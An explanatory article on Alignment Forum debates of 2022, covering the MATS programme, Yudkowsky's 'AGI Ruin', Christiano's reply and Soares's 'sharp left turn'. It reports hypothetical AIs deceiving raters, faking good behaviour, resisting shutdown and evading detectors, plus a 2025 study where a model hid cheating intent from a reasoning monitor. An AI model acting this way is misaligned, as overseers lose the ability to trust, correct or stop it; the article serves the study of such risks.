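# The Alignment Forum in 2022: AGI Ruin, Simulators and shard theory

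## The Alignment Forum and the researchers who joined it in 2022

The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, a problem they call alignment. It opened in 2018 and became the main outlet for a small field with few journals or conferences of its own. In 2022 its members argued over whether anyone could solve alignment before somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. They also argued over what kind of thing training a neural network produces. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expected failure, and Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a theory of how training forms values, and a writer using the name janus argued that language models are best understood as simulators. A wave of newcomers also arrived that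 year, many of them on stipends to learn the subject.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, in 2000, and both he and Soares worked there in 2022. Christiano started the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also a non-profit, in 2021 after leaving OpenAI.

### How the forum works

The team behind LessWrong, an older discussion site about reasoning and AI, built and runs the Alignment Forum. A board drawn largely from alignment organisations oversees major decisions. The forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. *AI Alignment Forum*, an encyclopaedia entry hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the test version to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October. By the forum's third anniversary, several hundred researchers had written about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments.

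Few people can post directly on the Alignment Forum. The forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), put the membership at 50 to 100 and said it would not grow quickly. A job in alignment research did not guarantee membership. The administrators usually waited until several existing members were excited about someone's work, partly because every member can also promote other people's writing to the forum. Non-members could post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator would promote the piece or, from August 2021, submit it to the forum and wait a few days for a decision.

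The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share one codebase and one database. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone may comment. The Alignment Forum shows only members' comments and those a member has copied over from LessWrong, which happens automatically when a member replies to one from the forum. So most of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, and the forum is closer to a filtered view of it than to a separate community.

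That filter caused problems. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a PhD student researching interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, described applying twice in 2020 and hearing nothing either time. Without membership, the student could not answer comments on a post under their own profile. The reading list for beginners had problems too. The FAQ recommended four long series of posts. One reader who took the advice literally in late 2021 started with the first, MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, and found it a confusing introduction. Another reader pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability.

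### The ideas the arguments assume

Yudkowsky began *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, by telling readers who didn't already know the terms "orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence" to find another introduction. Both terms come from philosophy, while the rest of the forum's shared vocabulary comes from machine learning.

A neural network is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Gradient descent is the standard way to set them. Developers choose a loss $L$, a number that is high when the network does badly on its training data. A computer then works out which small change to the parameters $\theta$ would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process many times:

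$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The developers choose the data and the loss, but they do not write the procedure that the trained parameters carry out, and they mostly cannot read it. Much of the disagreement on the forum in 2022 was over guesses about that procedure.

In self-supervised learning, the data supply their own answers. A language model sees the start of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its loss is $-\log p(\text{actual next word})$, averaged over an enormous quantity of writing. A model with only this training is a base model. Reinforcement learning works from a score instead. The system takes an action $a$ in a situation $s$, receives a reward $R$, and in the simplest version changes like this:

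$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to that action. A large reward makes the action likelier the next time something similar comes up. By 2022 companies were combining the two methods, first training a base model on text and then using reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it encounters later. Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a standard example in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always sat at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still run and jump as well as before, but it had learned to aim for something other than what the reward was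 for. Training could not have revealed this difference, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end.

The same example shows the split between outer and inner alignment, terms that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. Outer alignment means that the loss or reward captures what the designers want. A cleaning robot that is rewarded when a camera sees no mess has an outer alignment problem, because covering the camera earns the same reward as cleaning. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. The coin agent has an inner alignment problem, because it learned the wrong target even though the reward was fine.

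Orthogonality, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated it in 2012, is the thesis that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. It implies that a very intelligent system need not be kind, but it leaves open which goals training tends to produce. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources, because those help with almost anything. If both are true, a capable AI with an arbitrary goal has reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. How worrying this is depends on how closely trained networks resemble agents with goals, which the forum's members disagreed about.

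### SERI MATS

SERI MATS, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, is the best documented of the programmes that brought people to the forum. It started in late 2021 as a six-week trial with one mentor, Hubinger. Each participant chose an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, and wrote an explanation and extension of it.

The organisers explained their reasoning in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022). The field had no settled paradigm, so they wanted to support many research agendas at once, hoping they would not all fail together. They thought people learned faster from one-to-one work with an experienced researcher than from a reading list, and that many capable people were staying out of the field for mundane reasons such as money or not knowing anyone. Mentors' time was the scarce resource, so each mentor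 wrote their own entrance questions, and the organisers said they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. New scholars worked on their mentor's agenda before pursuing their own ideas.

The summer cohort read and discussed an agenda online from 6 June to 1 July, for about ten hours a week, then spent two weeks on a trial project. Those who passed went to Berkeley from 25 July to 16 September. Scholars received $6,000 for the first part and $16,000 for the second, plus housing and office space. The call for applications named six mentors: Hubinger, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. *Summer 2022*, MATS's own history of the programme, reports 31 fellows and seven mentors.

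The winter cohort was nearly twice the size, with 58 fellows and 17 mentors according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. It trained online from 7 November and met in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023. *SERI MATS Program* (2022) listed Soares, Turner and Pope among the mentors, so a newcomer that autumn could apply to study under a mentor on either side of one of the year's main arguments. Mentors met their scholars for an hour or two a week.

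Much of the scholars' early writing explained or criticised their mentors' ideas. The summer's trial projects ended on 15 July, and by 18 July scholars had posted *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, *Training goals for large language models* and a summary of Hubinger's "training stories". An explanation of a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, another mentor, appeared in November, and a critique of it followed the next day. Shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of values, grew partly inside the programme. In *Team Shard Status Report*, Udell (2022) described the group behind it as "on paper siloed" under Wentworth's stream but in practice spreading across Berkeley. A scholar in the winter cohort then tried to break the theory into separately testable parts in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*.

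The work that other researchers later cited most was experimental. Fellows from the winter cohort contributed to experiments on steering language models by adding a vector to their internal activations, detecting when they lie by asking unrelated follow-up questions, and measuring how often assistants tell users what they want to hear. The programme had "theory" in its name at the time, but its initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Two members of that cohort also founded research organisations, Marius Hobbhahn with Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland with Timaeus.

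The programme has kept growing, and by summer 2026 it was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The ratio of fellows to mentors has fallen from more than four to one in summer 2022 to little more than one to one, so the shortage of mentors that shaped the original design has eased considerably. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announced the first autumn cohort as part of a move to three cohorts a year, and that cohort finished on 4 December 2026. *Applying to MATS* gives a total of more than 500 researchers since late 2021.

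MATS reported on its website in December 2026 that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni worked in AI alignment, transparency and security, and counted more than 215 publications in four years. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* had earlier reported that about 80% worked in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded startups. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) looks most closely at the early cohorts, with a survey of 72 people from the first four. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% did alignment research independently. Only one respondent in the tabulated answers worked on making AI more capable. A correction added two more who had replied late, and two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic.

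These numbers probably make the programme look somewhat better than it is. Fewer than half of the alumni answered the 2024 survey, and MATS warned that respondents to a 2025 survey, which had 123 replies, leaned heavily towards the engaged and successful. There is also no comparison group, and people who compete for a place in an alignment programme were likely to look for alignment work anyway. About the best evidence on whether MATS made a difference is that 78% of respondents in 2024 thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it.

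### Other programmes and their funders

MATS expected applicants to know roughly what AGI Safety Fundamentals taught. A Cambridge effective altruism group ran this part-time online course of readings and group discussions, using a curriculum by Richard Ngo. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.) Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit, ran MLAB, a bootcamp of a few weeks in which participants built and trained neural networks. Refine, an incubator at Conjecture, the London company where janus worked, sought people with research ideas unlike the existing ones. PIBBSS, a summer fellowship, paired alignment mentors with researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, such as biology and the social sciences.

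Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was a major backer of Redwood and also funded MATS. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)* records grants of $1,008,127 towards the summer cohort, or about $33,000 per fellow. Its *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* records $1,538,000 towards the winter cohort, or about $27,000 per fellow. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller effective altruist fund, paid the winter stipends separately.

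The other big source was the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. As late as October, a LessWrong commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy and FTX were both ready to give huge sums but didn't have enough places to put them. The winter call for MATS named the Future Fund as a place where scholars might later apply for money to work independently. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, four days after the winter cohort's training began. The cohort continued on its other funding, but when its members finished in February, they had one fewer large funder to apply to.

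### More posts, and doubts about them

The growth was easy to see on LessWrong. In October 2022, a member of the site's team reported in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* that no main topic had accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021. From April 2022, posts about AI rose sharply while other topics held steady, and much of the time the front page was almost entirely AI. LessWrong carried 5,330 posts in 2022, up from 4,506 in 2021. That 18% rise is smaller than the October discussion suggests, but if the other topics did stay flat, AI accounts for most of the roughly 800 extra posts.

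The post's author attributed the increase to two gloomy essays by Yudkowsky, two striking new models (Google's PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2), and recruitment programmes such as MATS and Refine. *AGI Ruin* and the summer cohort of MATS can't have set off the jump in April, because the essay appeared and the cohort started in June. The timing better fits Yudkowsky's earlier essay, which announced a MIRI strategy of "Death With Dignity", and the two models, all of which came out at the start of April.

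One reader complained that there was now so much AI writing that they read almost none of it. When they skimmed posts, most looked like something they had thought about before, and because authors rarely cited earlier work, a reader could not tell new ideas from reinvented ones. Another commenter noted that newcomers were being encouraged to post on LessWrong to get noticed and find a job, which gave them a reason to publish even if they had little to add. A third criticised the older material that shaped newcomers' thinking, arguing that Yudkowsky's essays of the late 2000s treated the brain as a jumble of special-purpose evolved parts, whereas deep learning had since favoured simple, general learning methods. Others in the thread asked which passages depended on that assumption and were not satisfied with the reply.

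Critics of the training programmes had related worries: that there would be more aspiring researchers than jobs, that some of the talent would end up speeding up AI development, and that people who were naive or too deferential would dilute the field. The organisers responded in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. The mentor model helps with naivety but less with deference, since beginners start on someone else's research agenda. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful to go back to.

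LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on each year's posts more than a year later, gives some idea of which ones lasted. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists the choices of 333 voters among 168 finalists. *AGI Ruin* came first, "Death With Dignity" second, and Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, third. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* was fifth, and his attack on the distinction between inner and outer alignment was thirteenth. *The shard theory of human values*, which he wrote with Pope, was 49th. Soares took 14th place with a critique of other researchers' plans and 43rd with his essay on the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. janus's *Simulators* finished 15th, though it was third when nominations closed, according to RobertM (2023) in *The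 LessWrong 2022 Review*. Voters were scoring importance rather than agreement, so a list of reasons for doom and a long rebuttal of it could both finish in the top three.

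## Yudkowsky's case for near-certain failure and Christiano's reply

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He argued that humanity was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and that people working on it should keep improving the odds without getting emotionally attached to winning. Because of the date, some readers were unsure how much of this he meant. A MIRI colleague then posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, saying that the only jokes were the title and one answer in the question-and-answer section, where Yudkowsky half pretended that the rest of the essay was an April Fools' joke. Not everyone at MIRI was equally pessimistic. In a survey by the same colleague a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

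Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit of measurement, the log odds of human survival. If $p$ is the probability that humanity survives, the log odds in bits are

$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and each extra bit doubles the odds. Going from 1% to 2% moves the odds from 1:99 to 1:49, a gain of about 1 bit. Going from 50% to 51% gains only about 0.06 bits. Both changes add one percentage point to the chance of survival, but the first earns nearly eighteen times as much dignity.

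Yudkowsky chose to measure progress in log odds partly for motivation. Someone who thinks survival is almost hopeless can do excellent work and still see the chance go from roughly 0% to roughly 0%. *MIRI’s "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* says he proposed replacing the goal of survival with the goal of raising its log odds, which a person can make progress on. Christiano disagreed with most of the essay's factual claims but liked the measure because optimists and pessimists can agree on it. He imagined a research breakthrough that cuts an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The optimist's gain is ten times the pessimist's in percentage points, but the two are close in bits, at 1.2 and 1.0.

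Maximizing log odds can lead to bad choices if taken literally as a goal. Suppose a safe plan leaves a 0.5% chance of survival, while a gamble leaves either 0.1% or 1% with equal probability. The gamble has the better average chance of survival, 0.55%. But its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the safe plan, so someone maximizing dignity would reject it. A commenter on the essay raised this problem, and the reply was that dignity is a guide for short-term choices, when many more opportunities remain, much as a gambler who expects to keep playing stakes only part of their money each time. The long-run goal is still the plain probability of survival.

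Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, did not object to Yudkowsky's strategy but thought its name would put people off. "Dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, so it suggests accepting death rather than fighting it. Ladish preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which unlikely draws, or "outs", could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. Commenters objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive, so people who think they have found the only out may do something reckless to reach it and ruin other outs they hadn't noticed. Ladish agreed that this was a risk but worried more about people not looking for plans at all, and mentioned a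 leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky gave his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 items that he called poorly organised. His standard for success was low. He would accept an AI that could carry out the necessary task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would count alignment as solved if anyone survived.

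He also did not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared what the textbook would contain to a simple fix from the history of neural networks. For decades most networks passed signals through the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Gradient descent multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so ten layers shrink the training signal by a factor of a million or more, leaving aside the effect of the weights. Later networks used $\max(x, 0)$, whose slope is 1 for any positive input. This fix took decades to find, and Yudkowsky expected dangerous AI to arrive before anyone found similar fixes for alignment.

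Yudkowsky's argument starts from the "first critical try" (item 3), the first use of an AI able to kill everyone if it is misaligned. His usual example was an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, gets someone to mix the resulting proteins, and so builds microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. These details matter less than the lack of a second attempt. Researchers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they would not survive a fatal mistake to learn from it.

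Yudkowsky also argued that time is limited, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving (item 4). He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the careful developers held back, they would only delay a careless one from succeeding. He concluded that somebody has to use an aligned AI to stop everyone else, which he called a pivotal act (item 6). His example was burning all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he didn't advocate this and only wanted to indicate how much power the task would take. He thought an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to perform a pivotal act (item 7).

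Yudkowsky argued that developers cannot let an AI try lethal things and correct it afterwards, so they must train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones (item 10). This is the same kind of distribution shift that made the game agent run past the coin, but with much more at stake. Some problems may not appear in the safe conditions at all (item 13). One is an AI that behaves well to fool its programmers, which it can only do once it is fairly capable. Yudkowsky reasoned that, knowing nothing else, we should guess that this problem appears about halfway through the series of problems. Around half of them would then first appear when AIs may already be faking good behaviour.

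Human feedback does not establish whether an AI is aligned either. An AI can get the same high score by deceiving its raters as by doing what they want (item 18). Even honest raters make predictable mistakes, and an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly learns those mistakes too (item 20).

Another hope is corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky thought this conflicted with pursuing almost any goal, since an AI that has been shut down cannot achieve its goal (item 23). MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would allow a shutdown without also trying to cause one. Yudkowsky compared training for corrigibility to taking a system that has learned arithmetic and teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The system might give that answer in training, but everything else it had learned about numbers would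 work against the exception on new problems. The alternative is an AI whose goals exactly match what humanity would want on reflection, so that it needs no correcting. He thought human values were far too complicated to convey on a first try (item 24).

In 2022 nobody could look at the numbers inside a network and tell whether it was planning to kill people (item 25). Even if someone could catch such a plan in time, they wouldn't learn from it how to build a stronger AI that didn't plan to kill people (item 26). If developers train the AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they get partly fewer bad thoughts and partly ones that are harder to detect (item 27). Yudkowsky also thought people couldn't simply check the AI's plans before carrying them out, because any plan good enough for a pivotal act would rely on things they didn't understand (item 30).

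Yudkowsky supported all this with an analogy to human evolution and the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, which Soares made central to his own argument. But the technical problems are so severe because he thinks developers must carry out a pivotal act. Without that requirement, they could use weaker AIs for longer, keep the gap between training and use smaller, and check more of what the AIs produced. They lose all of these options if they need an AI that can overpower every other developer on Earth.

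### Christiano's reply

Christiano posted *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* on 19 June. It lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and states most of the disagreements without argument. Christiano agreed that AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. Once AI had a large impact, he expected the world to become unrecognisable within years rather than decades, and perhaps within months. He thought no existing plan was especially likely to work without a lot of revision.

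He also agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that nobody can learn from failures before it. Researchers had toy models of alignment failure, standards for interpretability they could not yet meet, and open theoretical questions. But nothing forced developers to wait for the answers, because companies could sell useful AI without solving alignment. Christiano thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem not much harder.

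He applied the same reasoning to problems that appear late. Researchers can study deceptive AI in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of the other problems, and if they succeed, they can then study the rest. The argument works only if they can tell whether they have succeeded. A method that merely taught the AI to deceive more carefully could look like a solution, which is why item 27 is important to this part of the dispute.

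Christiano expected AI to become useful for research before it became catastrophically dangerous. Systems that propose ideas, find faults in them and suggest changes would arrive gradually, and by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. Researchers could then get more done within the time limit. He conceded that this did not solve the problem, since if people can't solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AIs would.

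Christiano thought Yudkowsky's doubts about checking such work were clearly overconfident. He argued that in almost every area of research and development, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. This argument is strong where a bad answer fails visibly, as with a proof that has a gap or an engine that doesn't start. It is weaker for alignment proposals, because the failure may appear only in conditions nobody can test and the AI being checked may want the proposal to pass.

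Christiano rejected the idea of a pivotal act altogether. He argued that aligned AIs could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI might do, and by using up the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. None of these has to be decisive alone. He also thought a pivotal act made no political sense, because a company strong enough to restrict everyone else's computers could dictate a new world order, and governments would treat it as a threat to their existence.

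On interpretability, Christiano called Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic" and mostly ignorant of the field. He agreed that the problem was hard but thought Yudkowsky had offered general intuitions rather than arguments. He also gave little weight to MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility. He argued that people had put very little effort into the problem and that MIRI could not have solved most of the problems that ordinary research fields routinely solve.

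Yudkowsky had presented the list as something nobody else could have written. Christiano answered that an ARC report on getting AIs to reveal what they know had already described at least ten difficulties of similar severity, about half of which were also on Yudkowsky's list. A reader commented that they had kept a private list of disagreements that largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" and asked whether people had been waiting for Christiano to disagree first.

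### Opinions at DeepMind

In August 2022 eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their opinions on every item. They agreed most with Yudkowsky on nine items, disagreed most on four, and were split on sixteen. The counts below cover only the members who explained their rating in a comment. "Agree" includes "mostly agree", and "disagree" includes "mostly disagree".

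| Item | Claim | Agree | Unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alignment must work on the first critical try | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The world cannot just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | A pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | No weak AI could perform one | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | Alignment must carry over from safe to dangerous conditions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 13 | Many problems appear only at high intelligence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
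| 20 | Human raters make systematic errors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 23 | Corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | People confuse two unworkable approaches to alignment | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | Nobody knows what happens inside the networks | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 26 | Knowing would not be enough | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | Training against a detector teaches evasion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | People cannot check a plan powerful enough to save the world | 0 | 0 | 2 |

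Nobody commented on item 18, the one about reward and deception, but it was among the nine with the most agreement, so the team accepted much of the technical case. But people who agreed with a statement often doubted how much it mattered. All four who commented on item 26 mostly agreed that interpretability alone would not produce a safe AI, though one added that proof of an existing system trying to kill people would massively change the debate. Several agreed that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, but only under Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act.

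The pivotal act drew some of the strongest opposition. In the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*, Krakovna, a member of the team, called it "a very risky and bad idea" and objected that the concept assumes there is no other way to stop unaligned AI. She thought cooperation between Western AI companies was possible and worth trying. The team was less united on whether cooperation would be enough. This is a weak spot in the optimistic case, which needs to explain what would stop a careless developer if cooperation failed.

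### Later evidence

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky rarely made predictions anyone could check. One exception was a disagreement the two had recorded earlier in 2022 about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests would win gold at it, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The stake was "epistemic credit", and Yudkowsky would get one bit if it happened, because $\log_2(16/8) = 1$.

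Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the last contest that counted for the forecasts. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's model worked under the time limits for human contestants, without tools or the internet, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

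However, one bit means only that the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate as on Christiano's, and both had thought it could easily not happen. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals showed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder. The bet was about how fast AI would improve, so its result supports Yudkowsky on the time limit but has no bearing on whether an advanced AI would be misaligned.

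*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) provides more direct evidence on item 27. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks and had a second model read its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they heavily penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. This is very close to what Yudkowsky predicted, although the penalty acted on written text rather than on a reading of the network's internals. In 2022 one member of the DeepMind team had doubted how much the effect would matter in practice. The failure was harmless, and the OpenAI researchers recommended against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Christiano had said that researchers could learn from harmless failures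 in this way before the critical try.

Item 25, the claim that nobody has any idea what goes on inside a network, has held up less well. On the standard view, individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, which makes a network very hard to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to break the internal activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, many of which matched a recognisable concept. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore no longer fair as worded. But his test was whether anyone could tell if an AI was planning to kill people, and knowing which concepts are active is far from enough to tell that.

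### MIRI's turn to policy

In early 2024, before most of this evidence came in, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research. MIRI (2025) explained the change by saying that trends in the field were "increasingly pointing to disaster". In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt to developing superintelligence. In a discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, one commenter cited the book and its publicity as evidence that the organisation could succeed at something it had never tried.

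The new strategy of a worldwide halt is compatible with Yudkowsky's old argument. He had written in item 4 that restraint by the big developers only buys time unless progress in both chips and software stops worldwide. Christiano had argued in 2022 that getting governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but that its probability was still much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of the chance of survival.

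## Soares's sharp left turn and the shard theory of values

Soares compared training a neural network to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who want many other things, and he expected training to go wrong in the same way. Pope and Turner also drew evidence from humans, but they looked at how one person acquires values between birth and adulthood, and they were more hopeful. Much of the dispute was about whether training more closely resembles evolution or one person's development.

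### The sharp left turn

Inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and its relatives'. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, pointed out that our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of fitness, because they had no concept of it. Their descendants understand the concept, but they still invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

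Soares argued that many training tasks teach an AI system the same general lessons about how to think accurately and act effectively. He compared these skills to a well that a system slides into from many starting points. But the skills don't determine what the system is trying to achieve. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that merely happens to match the intended one during training, because that goal causes no errors there.

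Soares expected that an AI would at some point become skilled in fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, much as humans reached the Moon though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. He called this the sharp left turn. The AI would then face situations in which its goals no longer matched the intended ones. A trained habit of accepting shutdown would also fail, for the reason Yudkowsky gave when he discussed corrigibility. Soares did not assume that the AI would rewrite itself, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their brains.

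The same steps appear in four items of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky wrote that fast gains in ability may break, all at once, many of the conditions alignment relies on (item 15), and that training hard on an exact loss does not make that loss the system's goal (item 16). He also argued that contact with reality corrects a system's beliefs but not its goals (item 21), and that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, though he saw no equivalent for alignment (item 22).

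Soares illustrated the danger with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still avoids persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal. But its training to accept shutdown fails, and it may deceive its operators to stay on.

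Soares himself raised the objection that nothing could refute his theory. He said in advance that a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions would not reassure him, and that he expected AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could AIs passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not specify the thresholds and only hoped to recognise them. He admitted it was an "inconvenient property" of his view that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, because most of the warning evidence he expected had already arrived. The theory is hard to use because it gives a developer whose AI behaves well little guidance on whether to continue.

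In a follow-up essay, Soares responded to an objection from the alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar. Hebbar argued that each training update teaches an AI something about what its developers value as well as how to get things done, so with a good enough objective, developers could keep training until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares answered that this assumes all the AI's abilities come from training. Much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks, which built up without further help from natural selection. An AI could likewise improve by accumulating discoveries, and those would not bring its goals any closer to the intended ones. Soares's argument therefore depends on a period in which ability grows a great deal outside the process that shapes goals.

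### Breeding instead of evolution

Christiano thought natural selection was a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately, and he preferred the analogy of animal breeding. He thought humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans then kept supervising the breeding carefully, they could respond as each generation became more capable, and the programme might break down only far beyond current human abilities. Soares had conceded that people, unlike evolution, can foresee problems and adjust their training, but he did not think the existing proposals made enough use of this advantage.

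Christiano's analogy with animal breeding works best while researchers can still tell good behaviour from an imitation of it. Breeders choose animals by their behaviour, but unlike a dog, an AI that understands its training might fake good behaviour in order to be chosen.

Later in 2022, Krakovna and three colleagues at DeepMind made the threat more precise by dividing it into three claims: an AI's abilities generalize to many fields, the alignment methods that worked earlier stop working, and people cannot intervene to prevent or correct the change. Disaster requires all three, so a plan can succeed by preventing the second or third even if the jump in ability happens. The team suggested, among other things, finding a system that already has good goals and plans towards them before the jump. Such a system would have a reason to keep those goals as it became more capable. Instrumental convergence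 would then help the developers, but only if they had correctly identified the system's goals beforehand.

### Learning values within a lifetime

Pope objected to the evolution analogy more fundamentally. Evolution produced a brain that learns and some innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar, but adults' values grew out of their own experience. The genome therefore corresponds to the code that programmers write, and a person's life corresponds to the training run. Our ancestors never thought about genetic fitness, so their brains could not reward such thoughts, and it is unsurprising that people don't care much about fitness. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about what humans want before anyone starts rewarding them.

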